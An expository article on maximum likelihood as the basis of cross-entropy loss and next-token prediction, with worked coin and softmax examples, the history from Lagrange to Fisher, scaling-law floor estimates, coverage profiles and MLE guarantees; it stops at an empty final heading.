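# Maximum likelihood as the training principle behind cross-entropy and next-token prediction

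## Deriving a training loss from a likelihood

Maximum likelihood is a method for fitting a statistical model to data. Each setting of the model's adjustable numbers, its parameters, gives a probability to any possible data, and the method picks the setting that makes the observed data most probable. The statistician Ronald Fisher named the method and defended it in detail in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922). Loss functions in machine learning, the quantities that training reduces, are now usually derived from maximum likelihood. Examples include squared error and the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train language models to predict the next word of a text.

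### Ten throws of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 7 times in 10 throws. The model has one parameter, p, the probability of heads, and treats the throws as independent, so it gives the observed sequence the probability p⁷(1 − p)³. The likelihood is this expression treated as a function of p, with the throws held fixed. It equals 0.00222 at p = 0.7 and 0.00098 at p = 0.5, so the throws are about 2.3 times as probable under 0.7 as under 0.5. Counting every order in which 7 heads can occur would multiply both figures by 120 and leave the ratio unchanged. Under Fisher's definition, the likelihood only has to be proportional to the probability of the data, so such constant factors do not matter.

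With 7 successes in 10 trials, the likelihood is highest at p = 0.7. Its logarithm is 7 ln p + 3 ln(1 − p), which has slope 7/p − 3/(1 − p), and the slope is zero at p = 0.7. Fisher solved the general case of x successes in n trials and got p = x/n.

The figure 0.00222 is the likelihood of p = 0.7, not the probability that p is 0.7. The area under the likelihood curve between p = 0 and p = 1 is 1/1320, whereas the area under a probability curve must be 1. Only the ratios between likelihoods are meaningful.

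Likelihoods shrink fast as data accumulate. At p = 0.5, the likelihood of 1,100 throws is 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰, which ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Taking the logarithm avoids this by replacing the product with a sum, and because the logarithm is an increasing function, the best p stays the same. Dividing by the number of observations doesn't change the best p either, and it makes the results for ten throws and ten million comparable. Changing the sign gives a training loss, where smaller is better, called the average negative log-likelihood. For the coin, it is 0.611 at p = 0.7 and 0.693 at p = 0.5, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

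### From Lagrange to Fisher

People were maximizing the probability of their data long before 1922. *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood* (Stigler, 2007) starts the serious history with Joseph Louis Lagrange, who showed in 1769 that when observations fall into several categories, the observed relative frequencies are the probabilities that make the data most probable. The coin's 7/10 is the two-category case. In 1778 Daniel Bernoulli multiplied the densities of individual measurement errors and looked for the true value that made the product largest. Neither man gave much of an argument that his answer was a good one.

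Carl Friedrich Gauss gave a justification for least squares in 1809. He assumed a uniform prior, meaning that he treated all values of the unknowns as equally probable before seeing any data, and then chose the value that was most probable given the data. With normally distributed errors, this value is the least-squares estimate. Nineteenth-century textbooks kept the procedure but often left out the prior.

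In 1912, as a third-year undergraduate, Fisher published an "absolute criterion" for fitting curves, which chooses the parameters that maximize the sum of log f, where f is the density the curve gives to each observation. Aldrich (1997), in *R. A. Fisher and the Making of Maximum Likelihood 1912–1922*, counts three names and three justifications for the method over the following decade. Karl Pearson, the leading statistician of the day, added to the pressure for a better justification in 1916, when he invited Fisher to write a defence of the "Gaussian method". Stigler (2005), in *Fisher in 1921*, argues that this challenge strongly influenced Fisher's 1922 paper and that Fisher never acknowledged the influence.

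Fisher rejected inverse probability, the practice of attaching probabilities to the parameter itself. Hand (2015), in *From evidence to understanding*, explains the idea with a bent coin. The chance p that the coin lands heads is a direct probability, while a curve showing how probable each value of p is would be an inverse one. Fisher objected that such a curve needs a starting assumption, and that assuming all values are equally probable, out of ignorance, gives answers that depend on which variable describes the problem. His example replaces p with an angle θ such that sin θ = 2p − 1. If all values of p start out equally probable, 7 heads in 10 throws give a curve proportional to p⁷(1 − p)³, which peaks at 0.7. If all values of θ start out equally probable, the curve over p is proportional to p⁶·⁵(1 − p)²·⁵ and peaks at 0.722. The likelihood peaks at p = 0.7 whichever variable is used.

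In the same paper, Fisher admitted that he had based his 1912 argument on inverse probability. Historians still disagree about what he meant. Edwards (1997), in *What Did Fisher Mean by “Inverse Probability” in 1912–1922?*, thinks it wrong to conclude that the young Fisher was a Bayesian, since Fisher had already written in 1912 that his quantity could be used to compare parameter values but not as a probability distribution over them.

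The new justification concerned how estimates behave over repeated samples. Fisher wanted statistics that are sufficient, meaning that they keep all the information a sample holds about the parameter. For the coin, the number of heads is sufficient because the order of the throws adds nothing more. He believed that maximum likelihood always leads to a sufficient statistic, and the abstract printed in *Nature* in November 1921 stated this without qualification. In the published paper, however, he wrote that he was "not satisfied as to the mathematical rigour of any proof" he could offer. By 1925, as Stigler recounts, Fisher had recognised that in some problems no summary as short as the parameter itself is sufficient, so the maximum likelihood estimate cannot be either. The justification that lasted is that, under suitable conditions, the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows,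 with as little scatter as possible in large samples.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Machine learning mostly describes this same loss in terms from information theory. Let P be the distribution of the data and Q the model's distribution over the same outcomes.

Entropy: H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x)

Cross-entropy: H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) ln Q(x)

KL divergence: KL(P‖Q) = H(P, Q) − H(P) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

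The entropy of P is the average of −ln P(x) over outcomes x drawn from P, and it is the lowest average log loss that any model can reach on P. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln Q(x) over the same outcomes, which is the log loss of the model Q. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy, the part of the loss that a better model could remove. It is never negative, because ln t ≤ t − 1 implies that Σ P ln(Q/P) ≤ Σ P(Q/P − 1) ≤ 0, and KL is minus the first sum. It is zero only when P and Q are equal.

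For the coin, let P be the observed frequencies, 0.7 heads and 0.3 tails, and let the model be a fair coin. The model's loss is ln 2 = 0.693 nats per throw, which is the sum of the entropy of the frequencies, 0.611, and the KL divergence, 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082. Multiplying the KL divergence by ten throws and taking the exponential gives 2.3, the ratio of the likelihood under the observed frequencies, 0.00222, to the likelihood under the fair coin, 0.00098. A compression code designed for a fair coin uses 1 bit per throw, while the best code for these frequencies would average 0.88.

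That maximizing likelihood minimizes KL divergence takes two lines to prove. Write P̂ for the empirical distribution, which gives each of the m training examples a weight of 1/m, and Q_θ for the model with parameters θ:

KL(P̂‖Q_θ) = −H(P̂) − (1/m) Σᵢ ln Q_θ(xᵢ)

The entropy H(P̂) does not depend on θ, so the θ that minimizes the left side also maximizes the log-likelihood Σᵢ ln Q_θ(xᵢ).

The result applies to the training set. A fair coin gives 7 or more heads in 10 throws about 17% of the time. If the coin was fair, the fitted value p = 0.7 will average a loss of 0.780 nats per future throw, compared with 0.693 for p = 0.5, even though p = 0.7 had the lower loss on the training data.

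In section 5.5 of their 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville derive the loss the same way. They start with the product of the probabilities that the model gives to m independent examples, take the logarithm to get a sum, and divide by m to get an average over the empirical distribution. They then introduce the KL divergence between the empirical distribution and the model's distribution, and drop the term that depends only on the data. They acknowledge that the real target is the distribution that generated the examples, which nobody can access directly.

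The book also objects to the common habit of reserving the name "cross-entropy" for classification losses. Whatever distribution the model uses, its average negative log-likelihood on the training examples is a cross-entropy. Squared error is one too, with a Gaussian as the model. With continuous data, the loss can be negative because a density can exceed 1. The loss also can't be split into entropy plus KL divergence, because the empirical distribution is made of isolated points. Training requires only the average negative log-density, which is still well defined.

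### The recipe, worked for four distributions

In most applications the model predicts an output y from an input x, and the likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed outputs given their inputs. To derive a loss, we choose a distribution for y and have the model compute that distribution's parameters from x. The loss is the negative log probability of the observed y, after dropping whatever does not depend on the model's parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues count it as an advantage that the choice of distribution determines the loss, which removes the need to design one for each new model.

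For a yes-or-no output y, coded as 1 or 0, the distribution is a Bernoulli, as with the coin. If the model gives "yes" the probability q, the loss is −y ln q − (1 − y) ln(1 − q). Networks usually compute a score z that can be any number and convert it to a probability with the sigmoid function, q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of the loss with respect to z is then q − y. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" but z = −10, so q is about 0.00005. The slope is close to −1, and training corrects the mistake quickly. Squared error on the same q has a slope of about −0.00009, so training hardly corrects a model that is confidently wrong. The log loss avoids this problem because the logarithm undoes the exponential in the sigmoid.

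With K classes, the model computes a score z_k for each, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. When the observed class is c, the loss is −z_c + ln Σ exp(z_k). For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the loss is 0.41 if the observed class has score 2 and 2.41 if it has score 0. If the model is flexible enough, its training loss is lowest when the probability it gives each class equals that class's frequency among the training examples with the same input, which is Lagrange's result of 1769 applied to each input. A language model's loss uses the same formula, with one class for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary.

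Now let y be a quantity, such as a temperature, and suppose it scatters around the model's prediction f in a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation σ. The negative log-density is (y − f)²/(2σ²) + ln σ + ½ ln 2π. Because σ is fixed, only the first term depends on f, so maximizing the likelihood means minimizing squared error. The best f is the mean of y for the given x, even if the scatter isn't Gaussian, as long as the mean exists and the model can represent it.

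A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, with density exp(−|y − f|/b)/(2b). The same steps reduce the loss to the absolute error |y − f|, and the best f is the median. With σ = b = 1, an error of 10 units adds 50 nats to the loss under the Gaussian and 10 under the Laplace. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90, the Gaussian fit is 20 and the Laplace fit is 3. The better choice depends on how the forecast will be used. A hospital that forecasts patients' costs with absolute error will budget too little, because a few expensive patients pull the mean well above the median.

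| Output distribution | Loss | Assumption | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | −y ln q − (1 − y) ln(1 − q) | Yes or no, with cases independent given their inputs | Yeses come in longer runs than independent cases would produce |
| Softmax over classes | −z_c + ln Σ exp(z_k) | Exactly one class is right | Two labels that both fit an input get about half the probability each |
| Gaussian, fixed σ | (y − f)² | Symmetric errors, equal spread everywhere, large errors very rare | A few extreme points drag the fit; errors fan out for some inputs |
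| Laplace, fixed b | \|y − f\| | Symmetric errors, equal spread everywhere, large errors fairly common | Errors are lopsided, and forecasts add up to the wrong total |

Fisher gave an extreme example of the wrong choice. Lines drawn at random through a point one unit away from a straight line cross it at positions that follow what is now called a Cauchy distribution. Its tails are so heavy that the mean of 100 crossings is no better an estimate of the centre than a single crossing, though the median of a large sample works well. Stray observations often dominate an average, and Fisher thought it better to treat them as a sign that the errors are not normal than to throw them away, unless there is some other reason to reject them.

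If the model also learns σ, the term ln σ is no longer constant and has to stay in the loss. A model that fits some training points exactly can then send the loss to minus infinity by shrinking σ towards zero. Goodfellow and colleagues recommend regularization, which adds terms or constraints that rule out such solutions. One common form, weight decay, penalizes large parameters. This is mathematically the same as putting a Gaussian prior on the parameters and choosing their most probable values. Weight decay therefore returns to Gauss's use of a prior, now combined with Fisher's likelihood.

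### Which way the divergence runs

KL divergence is not symmetric, and likelihood training minimizes it from the data distribution P to the model distribution Q. Each outcome x contributes P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]. If x can occur, this term grows without limit as Q(x) approaches zero. If x never occurs, the term is zero whatever the value of Q(x). Assigning probability to outcomes that never occur still increases the divergence, because it leaves less for those that do, but the increase is modest. For example, if P is uniform over n outcomes and Q is uniform over kn outcomes that include them, the divergence is ln k.

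We can compare a model that is too broad with one that is too narrow, using data in which A and B each occur half the time and C and D never occur.

| Model | KL from data to model | KL from model to data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 each for A, B, C and D | 0.693 | infinite |
| 0.999999 for A, 0.000001 for B | 6.21 | 0.693 |

Likelihood training minimizes the divergence in the middle column. Cutting B's probability further, to one in a trillion, would raise the 6.21 to 13.1. A softmax never gives any class a probability of exactly zero, so its loss stays finite, but it has no upper bound. If the divergence is measured from model to data instead, the ranking reverses, and the model that ignores B scores much better.

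A practical reason for using the cross-entropy from data to model is that it can be estimated from just a set of examples and the model's probability for each. Estimating it in the opposite direction would require the data distribution's probability for whatever the model produces, which a training set doesn't provide.

The choice of direction matters most when no parameter setting fits the data. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate this with data that have two separate peaks and a single-Gaussian model. Minimizing the KL divergence from model to data fits the Gaussian to one peak and ignores the other, whereas maximum likelihood, which minimizes the divergence from data to model, stretches the Gaussian over both. If the peaks are at −3 and +3 with unit standard deviation, the maximum-likelihood Gaussian is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 3.16. Its density is highest at 0, in the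 gap between the peaks, where it is about 28 times the density of the data.

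## Training a language model by likelihood and reading its loss

For a language model, the data are documents, and maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the whole collection most probable. There are too many possible documents to assign each its own probability directly. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, put typical vocabularies at 30,000 to 100,000 tokens, and even a vocabulary of 30,000 allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ texts of ten tokens. The chain rule of probability splits a document's probability into a product of next-token probabilities, which a softmax can compute.

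### From documents to tokens

The probability of a document is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on to the end:

Q(x₁, …, xₙ) = Q(x₁) · Q(x₂ | x₁) · … · Q(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

−ln Q(x₁, …, xₙ) = −Σᵢ ln Q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The left side is the negative log-likelihood of the document, and the right side is the sum of its next-token losses, so minimizing one minimizes the other. Training treats separate documents as independent, so the losses also add up across the corpus. The tokens within a document, unlike the coin throws, don't have to be independent, because the chain rule holds for every distribution.

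Suppose a document has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, each computed from the tokens before it. The document's probability is the product, 0.08. The token losses are 0.693, 1.609 and 0.223 nats, which add up to 2.526, or −ln 0.08. The mean loss is 0.842 nats per token. Its exponential, 2.32, is the perplexity. The mean loss is the same as if each token had been one of 2.32 equally likely options.

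Perplexity depends on how the text is tokenized. If another tokenizer splits the same text into two tokens and the model still gives the whole text a probability of 0.08, the mean loss rises to 1.263 nats and the perplexity to 3.54. To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that the equivalence between modeling tokens and modeling documents ignores how much computation each requires. A program can write sentences such as "The prime factors of 8,633 are 89 and 97" by picking two primes, multiplying them and printing the result. A next-token predictor has to print the product first and then factor it, which cryptographers assume is infeasible for large enough primes. A network of a given size may therefore be unable to compute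 the right next-token probabilities, even though they exist.

### One training step

Kong and colleagues give the example of a text that begins "Yesterday, the weather was", where "nice" and "bad" are likely continuations and "cat" is not. Suppose these three words are the whole vocabulary, and the next word in the document is "bad". In a training step, the network computes a score for each token from the prefix. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of "bad", here 1.41 nats.

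| Token | Score | Probability | Target | Gradient | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nice | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.665 | 0.362 |
| bad | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | −0.755 | 0.551 |
| cat | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.087 |

The gradient column holds the slope of the loss with respect to each score. It equals the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target, which is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. This follows from the loss, −z_c + ln Σ exp(z_k), where c is the correct token. The first term has slope −1 with respect to the correct token's score and 0 with respect to the others. The second term's slope with respect to a score z_j is exp(z_j)/Σ exp(z_k), which is the predicted probability of token j.

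The last column shows the effect of subtracting the whole gradient from the scores once, which reduces the loss to 0.60. In a real network, the scores can't be changed directly. Backpropagation computes how each parameter affected the scores, and the optimizer changes all the parameters slightly, using a gradient averaged over many tokens.

This step lowers the probability of "nice", although it was a good continuation. Other documents raise it again, and these changes cancel out once the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data, whether or not the most frequent continuation is the best one.

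At the next position, the prefix is "Yesterday, the weather was bad", regardless of what the model predicted. Feeding in the true text lets a transformer, the usual kind of network for language models, compute the losses at all positions of a document in parallel. When the model later generates text, it continues its own output, so errors can build up.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss on responses the developer has chosen. For a prompt x and a response y, the loss is −Σ ln Q(yₕ | x, y₁, …, yₕ₋₁), usually summed over only the response tokens. The gradient has the same form as in pretraining, the first long round of training on general text.

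### What the data distribution is in practice

The derivations treat documents as samples from a distribution P, which in practice developers build. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compares models trained on several well-known corpora, including the Pile (a combination of 22 sources), C4 (cleaned web text), Dolma (web text, books, code and other material) and FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational quality).

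The data mixture, deduplication and filtering all change the likelihood, and therefore what the model learns to imitate. If a corpus takes a share w of its tokens from code and the rest from web pages, the training loss is w times the loss on code plus 1 − w times the loss on web pages. A page that appears 100 times counts as 100 observations, and deduplication reduces it to one. Filtering out a kind of text removes it from the distribution the model is trained to match.

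The loss on a single kind of text may barely change with these choices. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the loss of models with 1.28 billion parameters on recent web pages and found 0.510 nats per byte for those trained on C4 and 0.505 for those trained on Dolma. These two figures don't show how the models compare on code.

### The floor under the loss

A language model's expected loss on new text is the entropy of text plus the KL divergence between the distribution of text and the model's distribution. The entropy is the lowest expected loss any model can reach, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) notes that adding parameters and data does not lower it. Nobody knows the entropy of text, so nobody can measure a model's KL divergence directly from its loss.

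The difference between two models' losses is easier to interpret than either loss alone. When both models are scored on the same distribution, the entropy cancels, and Cao and Vempala show that the difference in mean loss times the document length equals the difference in KL divergence over whole documents. A developer can therefore tell which model is closer to the data without knowing how far either is from it.

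Reading the loss this way requires held-out text, because a network can memorize its training documents and push its loss on them below the entropy. The gap between training and test loss can also grow while test loss falls. In *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026) trained models on simple children's stories and found that longer contexts reduced both losses, but typically reduced training loss more.

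To estimate the floor, researchers train many models of different sizes, fit a curve to their losses and extrapolate. The best-known curve comes from the 2022 Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The Chinchilla team's fit put E at 1.69 nats per token. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. Their fit to these points put E at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The Chinchilla team confirmed that the original optimizer had stopped too early because it averaged the fitting errors instead of summing them. Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the two fits by likelihood, using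 a distribution whose negative log-likelihood is the fitting error. The new fit made the recovered data about 10¹⁸ times as probable as the original fit did, even with the original parameters unrounded.

For a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the two formulas give the following losses in nats per token.

| Part of the loss | 2022 fit | 2024 re-estimate |
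|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Due to limited model size | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Due to limited data | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.921 | 1.974 |

The two fits' totals differ by less than 3%, but the avoidable part is 0.227 nats in one and 0.157 in the other. Small errors in the fitted curve cause large errors in the estimated KL divergence.

Recent work gives more reasons to distrust a single value for the floor, which is one of the five parameters in each fit. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data, and searched for parameter values that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run, the resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Poor optimization explains some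 of this spread, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But in a synthetic example, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

The formula may also have the wrong shape. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it errs systematically when a model is very large for its data or very small for it. They raise the sum of the two avoidable terms to a power k and keep the floor outside:

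L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Also fitting k reduced the average error on the most distant test runs from 5.2% to 0.7% in one set of experiments, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% in another.

Forecasts of the total loss can still be very good. The developers of Delphi, a family of open research models, registered a forecast before the largest run, which trained 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a copy of the model card, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run. But similar totals can go with quite different floors, as the two Chinchilla fits show.

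Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate a floor of 0.317 nats per byte for web pages collected in August 2026, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. They call this uncertainty the most important limitation of their results. The figure can't be compared with Chinchilla's floor, which is per token. Three Delphi models with 9.7 billion parameters averaged 0.446 nats per byte on these pages, so the range implies that between 0.113 and 0.186 nats per byte were avoidable. The three models differed only in their random seeds, and pooling their predictions lowered the loss to 0.435. At least 0.011 nats per byte of their average loss was therefore avoidable, wherever the floor lies.

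The floor also depends on how much preceding text the model can use. Extra context never raises the entropy of the next token, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) hypothesizes that this entropy falls as a power of the context length towards a limiting value. So a floor estimated for short contexts is too high for a model that can use long ones.

### How the loss misleads

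Even an exact KL divergence is only an average, so two models can have the same value and differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose every question in a data set has one right answer, and the data set always contains that answer. One model gives the right answer a probability of 0.135 on every question. Another gives it a probability of 1 on 80% of the questions and 0.000045 on the rest. Both have a KL divergence of about 2 nats.

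Each model now answers by best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one that scores best on a test, such as whether a program runs correctly. Here the right answer always scores best if it is among the N responses.

| Questions solved | Even model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 draw | 14% | 80% |
| 10 draws | 77% | 80% |
| 1,000 draws | practically 100% | 81% |

The patchy model is much better with one draw and clearly worse with a thousand. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, capture the difference with a quantity they call the coverage profile. For a prompt x and a response y drawn from the data distribution P, it is the probability that the model Q makes the response at least N times less likely than the data do:

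Cov_N = Pr[P(y | x)/Q(y | x) ≥ N]

Lower is better. At N = 1,000 the even model scores 0 and the patchy model 0.2. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio, so it does limit the coverage profile:

Cov_N ≤ KL/ln(N/e), for N of at least e

With a KL divergence of 2 nats and N = 1,000, the bound is 2/5.91, or 0.34, so at most 34% of responses can be that badly covered. Both models in the table satisfy this. But the KL divergence in the bound is for the complete response, and it usually grows with length. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 2 nats over 200 tokens and 20 nats over 2,000. At 20 nats the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer rules anything out.

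Whether best-of-N works depends on coverage because a response with probability p takes about 1/p draws to appear. If the model makes good responses thousands of times rarer than they are in the data, a few hundred draws will probably miss them, and no method of picking the best draw can help. If the data contain good responses to the task, Chen and colleagues prove, best-of-N works when the model's coverage profile is good, and only then. They expect reinforcement learning after pretraining to also need some form of coverage, though the exact conditions are less well understood.

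Likelihood training often achieves better coverage than its KL divergence suggests. For example, a coin that lands on its edge once in 1,000 throws has a 90% chance of never doing so in 100 throws. If it never does, maximum likelihood gives that outcome a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.001, because the model fails on just one throw in 1,000. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result, mostly assuming that some parameter setting matches the data distribution exactly.

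Their main experiment shows what can happen when the network can't fit the data. They trained small transformers to find paths through graphs with eight layers of four nodes between a start and a target. In six layers, only one node led onward. The other two layers each offered a choice between an even-numbered and an odd-numbered node, so each graph had four valid paths. The training data contained one path per graph. At the two forks, this path took even nodes in even layers and odd nodes in odd layers in 90% of the graphs, and did the opposite in the other 10%. The prompt determined which rule applied, but only through a calculation too hard for the network to learn at this stage.

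After pretraining on a more varied mixture, the network trained on this one for 50,000 steps. Its KL divergence kept falling, but its coverage profile improved only until partway through and then worsened, as getting better at the common rule made the network worse at the rarer one. For large N, the coverage profile also predicted success with N attempts better than KL divergence did.

A simplified example shows how this is possible. A network that cannot identify which rule applies might give each of the two paths a probability of 0.5. Its KL divergence is then 0.693 nats, and ten draws include the right path 99.9% of the time. If the network instead gives the paths their actual frequencies, 0.9 and 0.1, its KL divergence falls to 0.325 nats and its success rate on a single draw rises from 50% to 82%. But success with ten draws drops to 96.5%, and the coverage profile at N = 5 rises from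 0 to 0.1. Which model is better depends on how many attempts the user can make.

This is a small artificial task designed to bring out the effect, but Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments by another group in which success over N attempts also fell as training went on. In a separate graph experiment of their own, KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, while the coverage profile at the end of training did not depend on path length.

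Developers usually choose the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) with the lowest held-out loss. The coverage profile can't replace the loss for this purpose, because it depends on the unknown probabilities of the data distribution. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that compares every pair of checkpoints. For each pair, it measures the share of held-out responses to which one checkpoint assigns at least N times the probability that the other does. A checkpoint's score is the largest share for which any other checkpoint assigns at least N times its probability, and the tournament selects the checkpoint with the lowest score. For example, if another checkpoint assigns at least 100 times as much probability to 8% of the responses, the first checkpoint's score at N = 100 is at least 0.08.

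In the graph experiment, the tournament picked checkpoints that succeeded more often over N attempts than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence did. The tournament needs only the probabilities that the candidates assign to held-out responses. Its guarantee holds even when no candidate matches the data distribution, but the guarantee is relative to the best candidate. If every checkpoint assigns an extremely low probability to the same good response, comparing the checkpoints will not reveal the problem.

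## Checking what the fitted model reproduces and where it errs

Comparing checkpoints shows which candidate is best, but not how close the best one comes to the data. Several theorems about maximum likelihood address this. The oldest are about the parameters and assume that the data come from the model at some true parameter value. DasGupta's textbook chapter *Maximum Likelihood Estimates* lists the main conditions. Different parameter values must give different distributions, the likelihood must be smooth, the range of possible data must not depend on the parameter, and the true value must not lie at the edge of the allowed range.

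Under these conditions the estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as the sample grows. If the likelihood has several peaks, the theorem guarantees this for only one of them and doesn't identify which. Under further smoothness conditions, the estimate is also asymptotically normal, meaning that in large samples its errors approximately follow a bell curve with variance close to 1/(nI(θ)). Here n is the number of observations and I(θ) is the Fisher information, the average curvature of one observation's negative log-likelihood at the true value. For the coin, I(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), so if p = 0.7 the standard error is 0.145 after 10 throws and 0.0145 after 1,000.

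By the Cramér–Rao bound, an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average over repeated samples, has a variance of at least 1/(nI(θ)). An estimate that reaches this variance in large samples is efficient. For the coin, the estimate x/n reaches it at every sample size.

### Two counterexamples

In 1951 Joseph Hodges produced an estimator that beats maximum likelihood in large samples, which statisticians had long believed impossible because maximum likelihood is efficient. For n observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and standard deviation 1, the maximum likelihood estimate is the sample mean. Hodges's estimator, in its simplest form, is zero when the sample mean lies within n^(−1/4) of zero, and the sample mean otherwise. If θ is exactly 0, this is almost always exactly right, and for any other fixed θ it does as well as the sample mean once n is large enough.

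Hodges's estimator does worse than the sample mean when θ is close to zero but not equal to it. With 10,000 observations, the cutoff is 0.1 and the sample mean has a standard error of 0.01. If θ = 0.05, Hodges's estimator almost always returns 0, an error of five standard errors. With more data, the problem persists but occurs at values closer to zero. Lucien Le Cam proved in 1953 that an estimator can beat the bound only on a set of parameter values with total length zero, and Stigler reports that statisticians now regard the example as ingenious but minor.

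Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published a more worrying example in 1948. Suppose a laboratory weighs thousands of objects twice each on a scale whose errors have an unknown variance σ². Each object's weight is a parameter, which maximum likelihood estimates as the midpoint of the two readings. It estimates σ² as the average squared deviation from these midpoints. If an object's readings differ by d, each lies d/2 from the midpoint, so its squared deviation is d²/4. The average of d² is 2σ², so the variance estimate converges to σ²/2, half the true value, as the laboratory weighs more objects.

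Doubling the estimate corrects it in this case. The estimate fails because the number of parameters grows as fast as the data. Developers of language models also add parameters as they add data, so theorems that assume a fixed number of parameters do not apply directly to these models.

### When no parameter setting is right

When a model is misspecified, no parameter setting matches the data distribution. The average loss on the sample still approaches the cross-entropy as the sample grows, so the estimate approaches the setting whose distribution is closest to the data distribution in KL divergence.

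The closest parameter setting can still predict poorly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", but in both cases it sees only "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, the closest trigram model gives "her" and "his" a probability of 0.5 each. It picks the wrong word half the time, and more training data doesn't reduce this error.

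For neural networks, guarantees about parameters mean little even when the model is correctly specified, because the first of DasGupta's conditions fails. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the parameters but none of the outputs. A layer of 1,000 units has more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ equivalent orderings, so training has no single true setting to approach. Theorems about distributions directly concern the text a network produces, which is what users care about.

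### A guarantee about whole texts

These theorems often use the Hellinger distance, whose square is

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

The squared distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no outcome in common. It stays finite even when KL divergence is infinite. For the model that gave zero probability to a coin landing on its edge, it is only about 0.001.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, state a bound from earlier work by Foster and colleagues. Let Π be a finite set of |Π| candidate models that includes the true distribution P. If maximum likelihood picks the model Q from this set using n independent texts, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

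D²(P, Q) ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n

Maximum likelihood can select a wrong candidate at squared distance h² from P only if that candidate gives the n texts at least as high a likelihood as P does. The chance of this is at most the average square root of the likelihood ratio, which equals (1 − h²/2)ⁿ and is therefore at most e^(−nh²/2). With |Π| candidates, the chance of selecting any candidate at least this far from P is at most |Π|e^(−nh²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for h² gives the bound.

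For a million candidates, δ = 0.01 and n = 100,000, the squared distance is at most 0.00037 and the distance at most 0.019. The average score of the model's outputs on any quality measure from 0 to 1 is therefore at most 0.019 below the data's average. For example, if 90% of the programs in the data run correctly, at least 88.1% of the model's programs will.

The bound does not depend on the length of the texts, because each complete text counts as one outcome, so longer texts need not increase the distance. But a million candidates is very few. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, and by the same counting it would need about 60 trillion texts to reach the same distance, so the bound gives no useful figure for a real language model.

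### Whether errors compound

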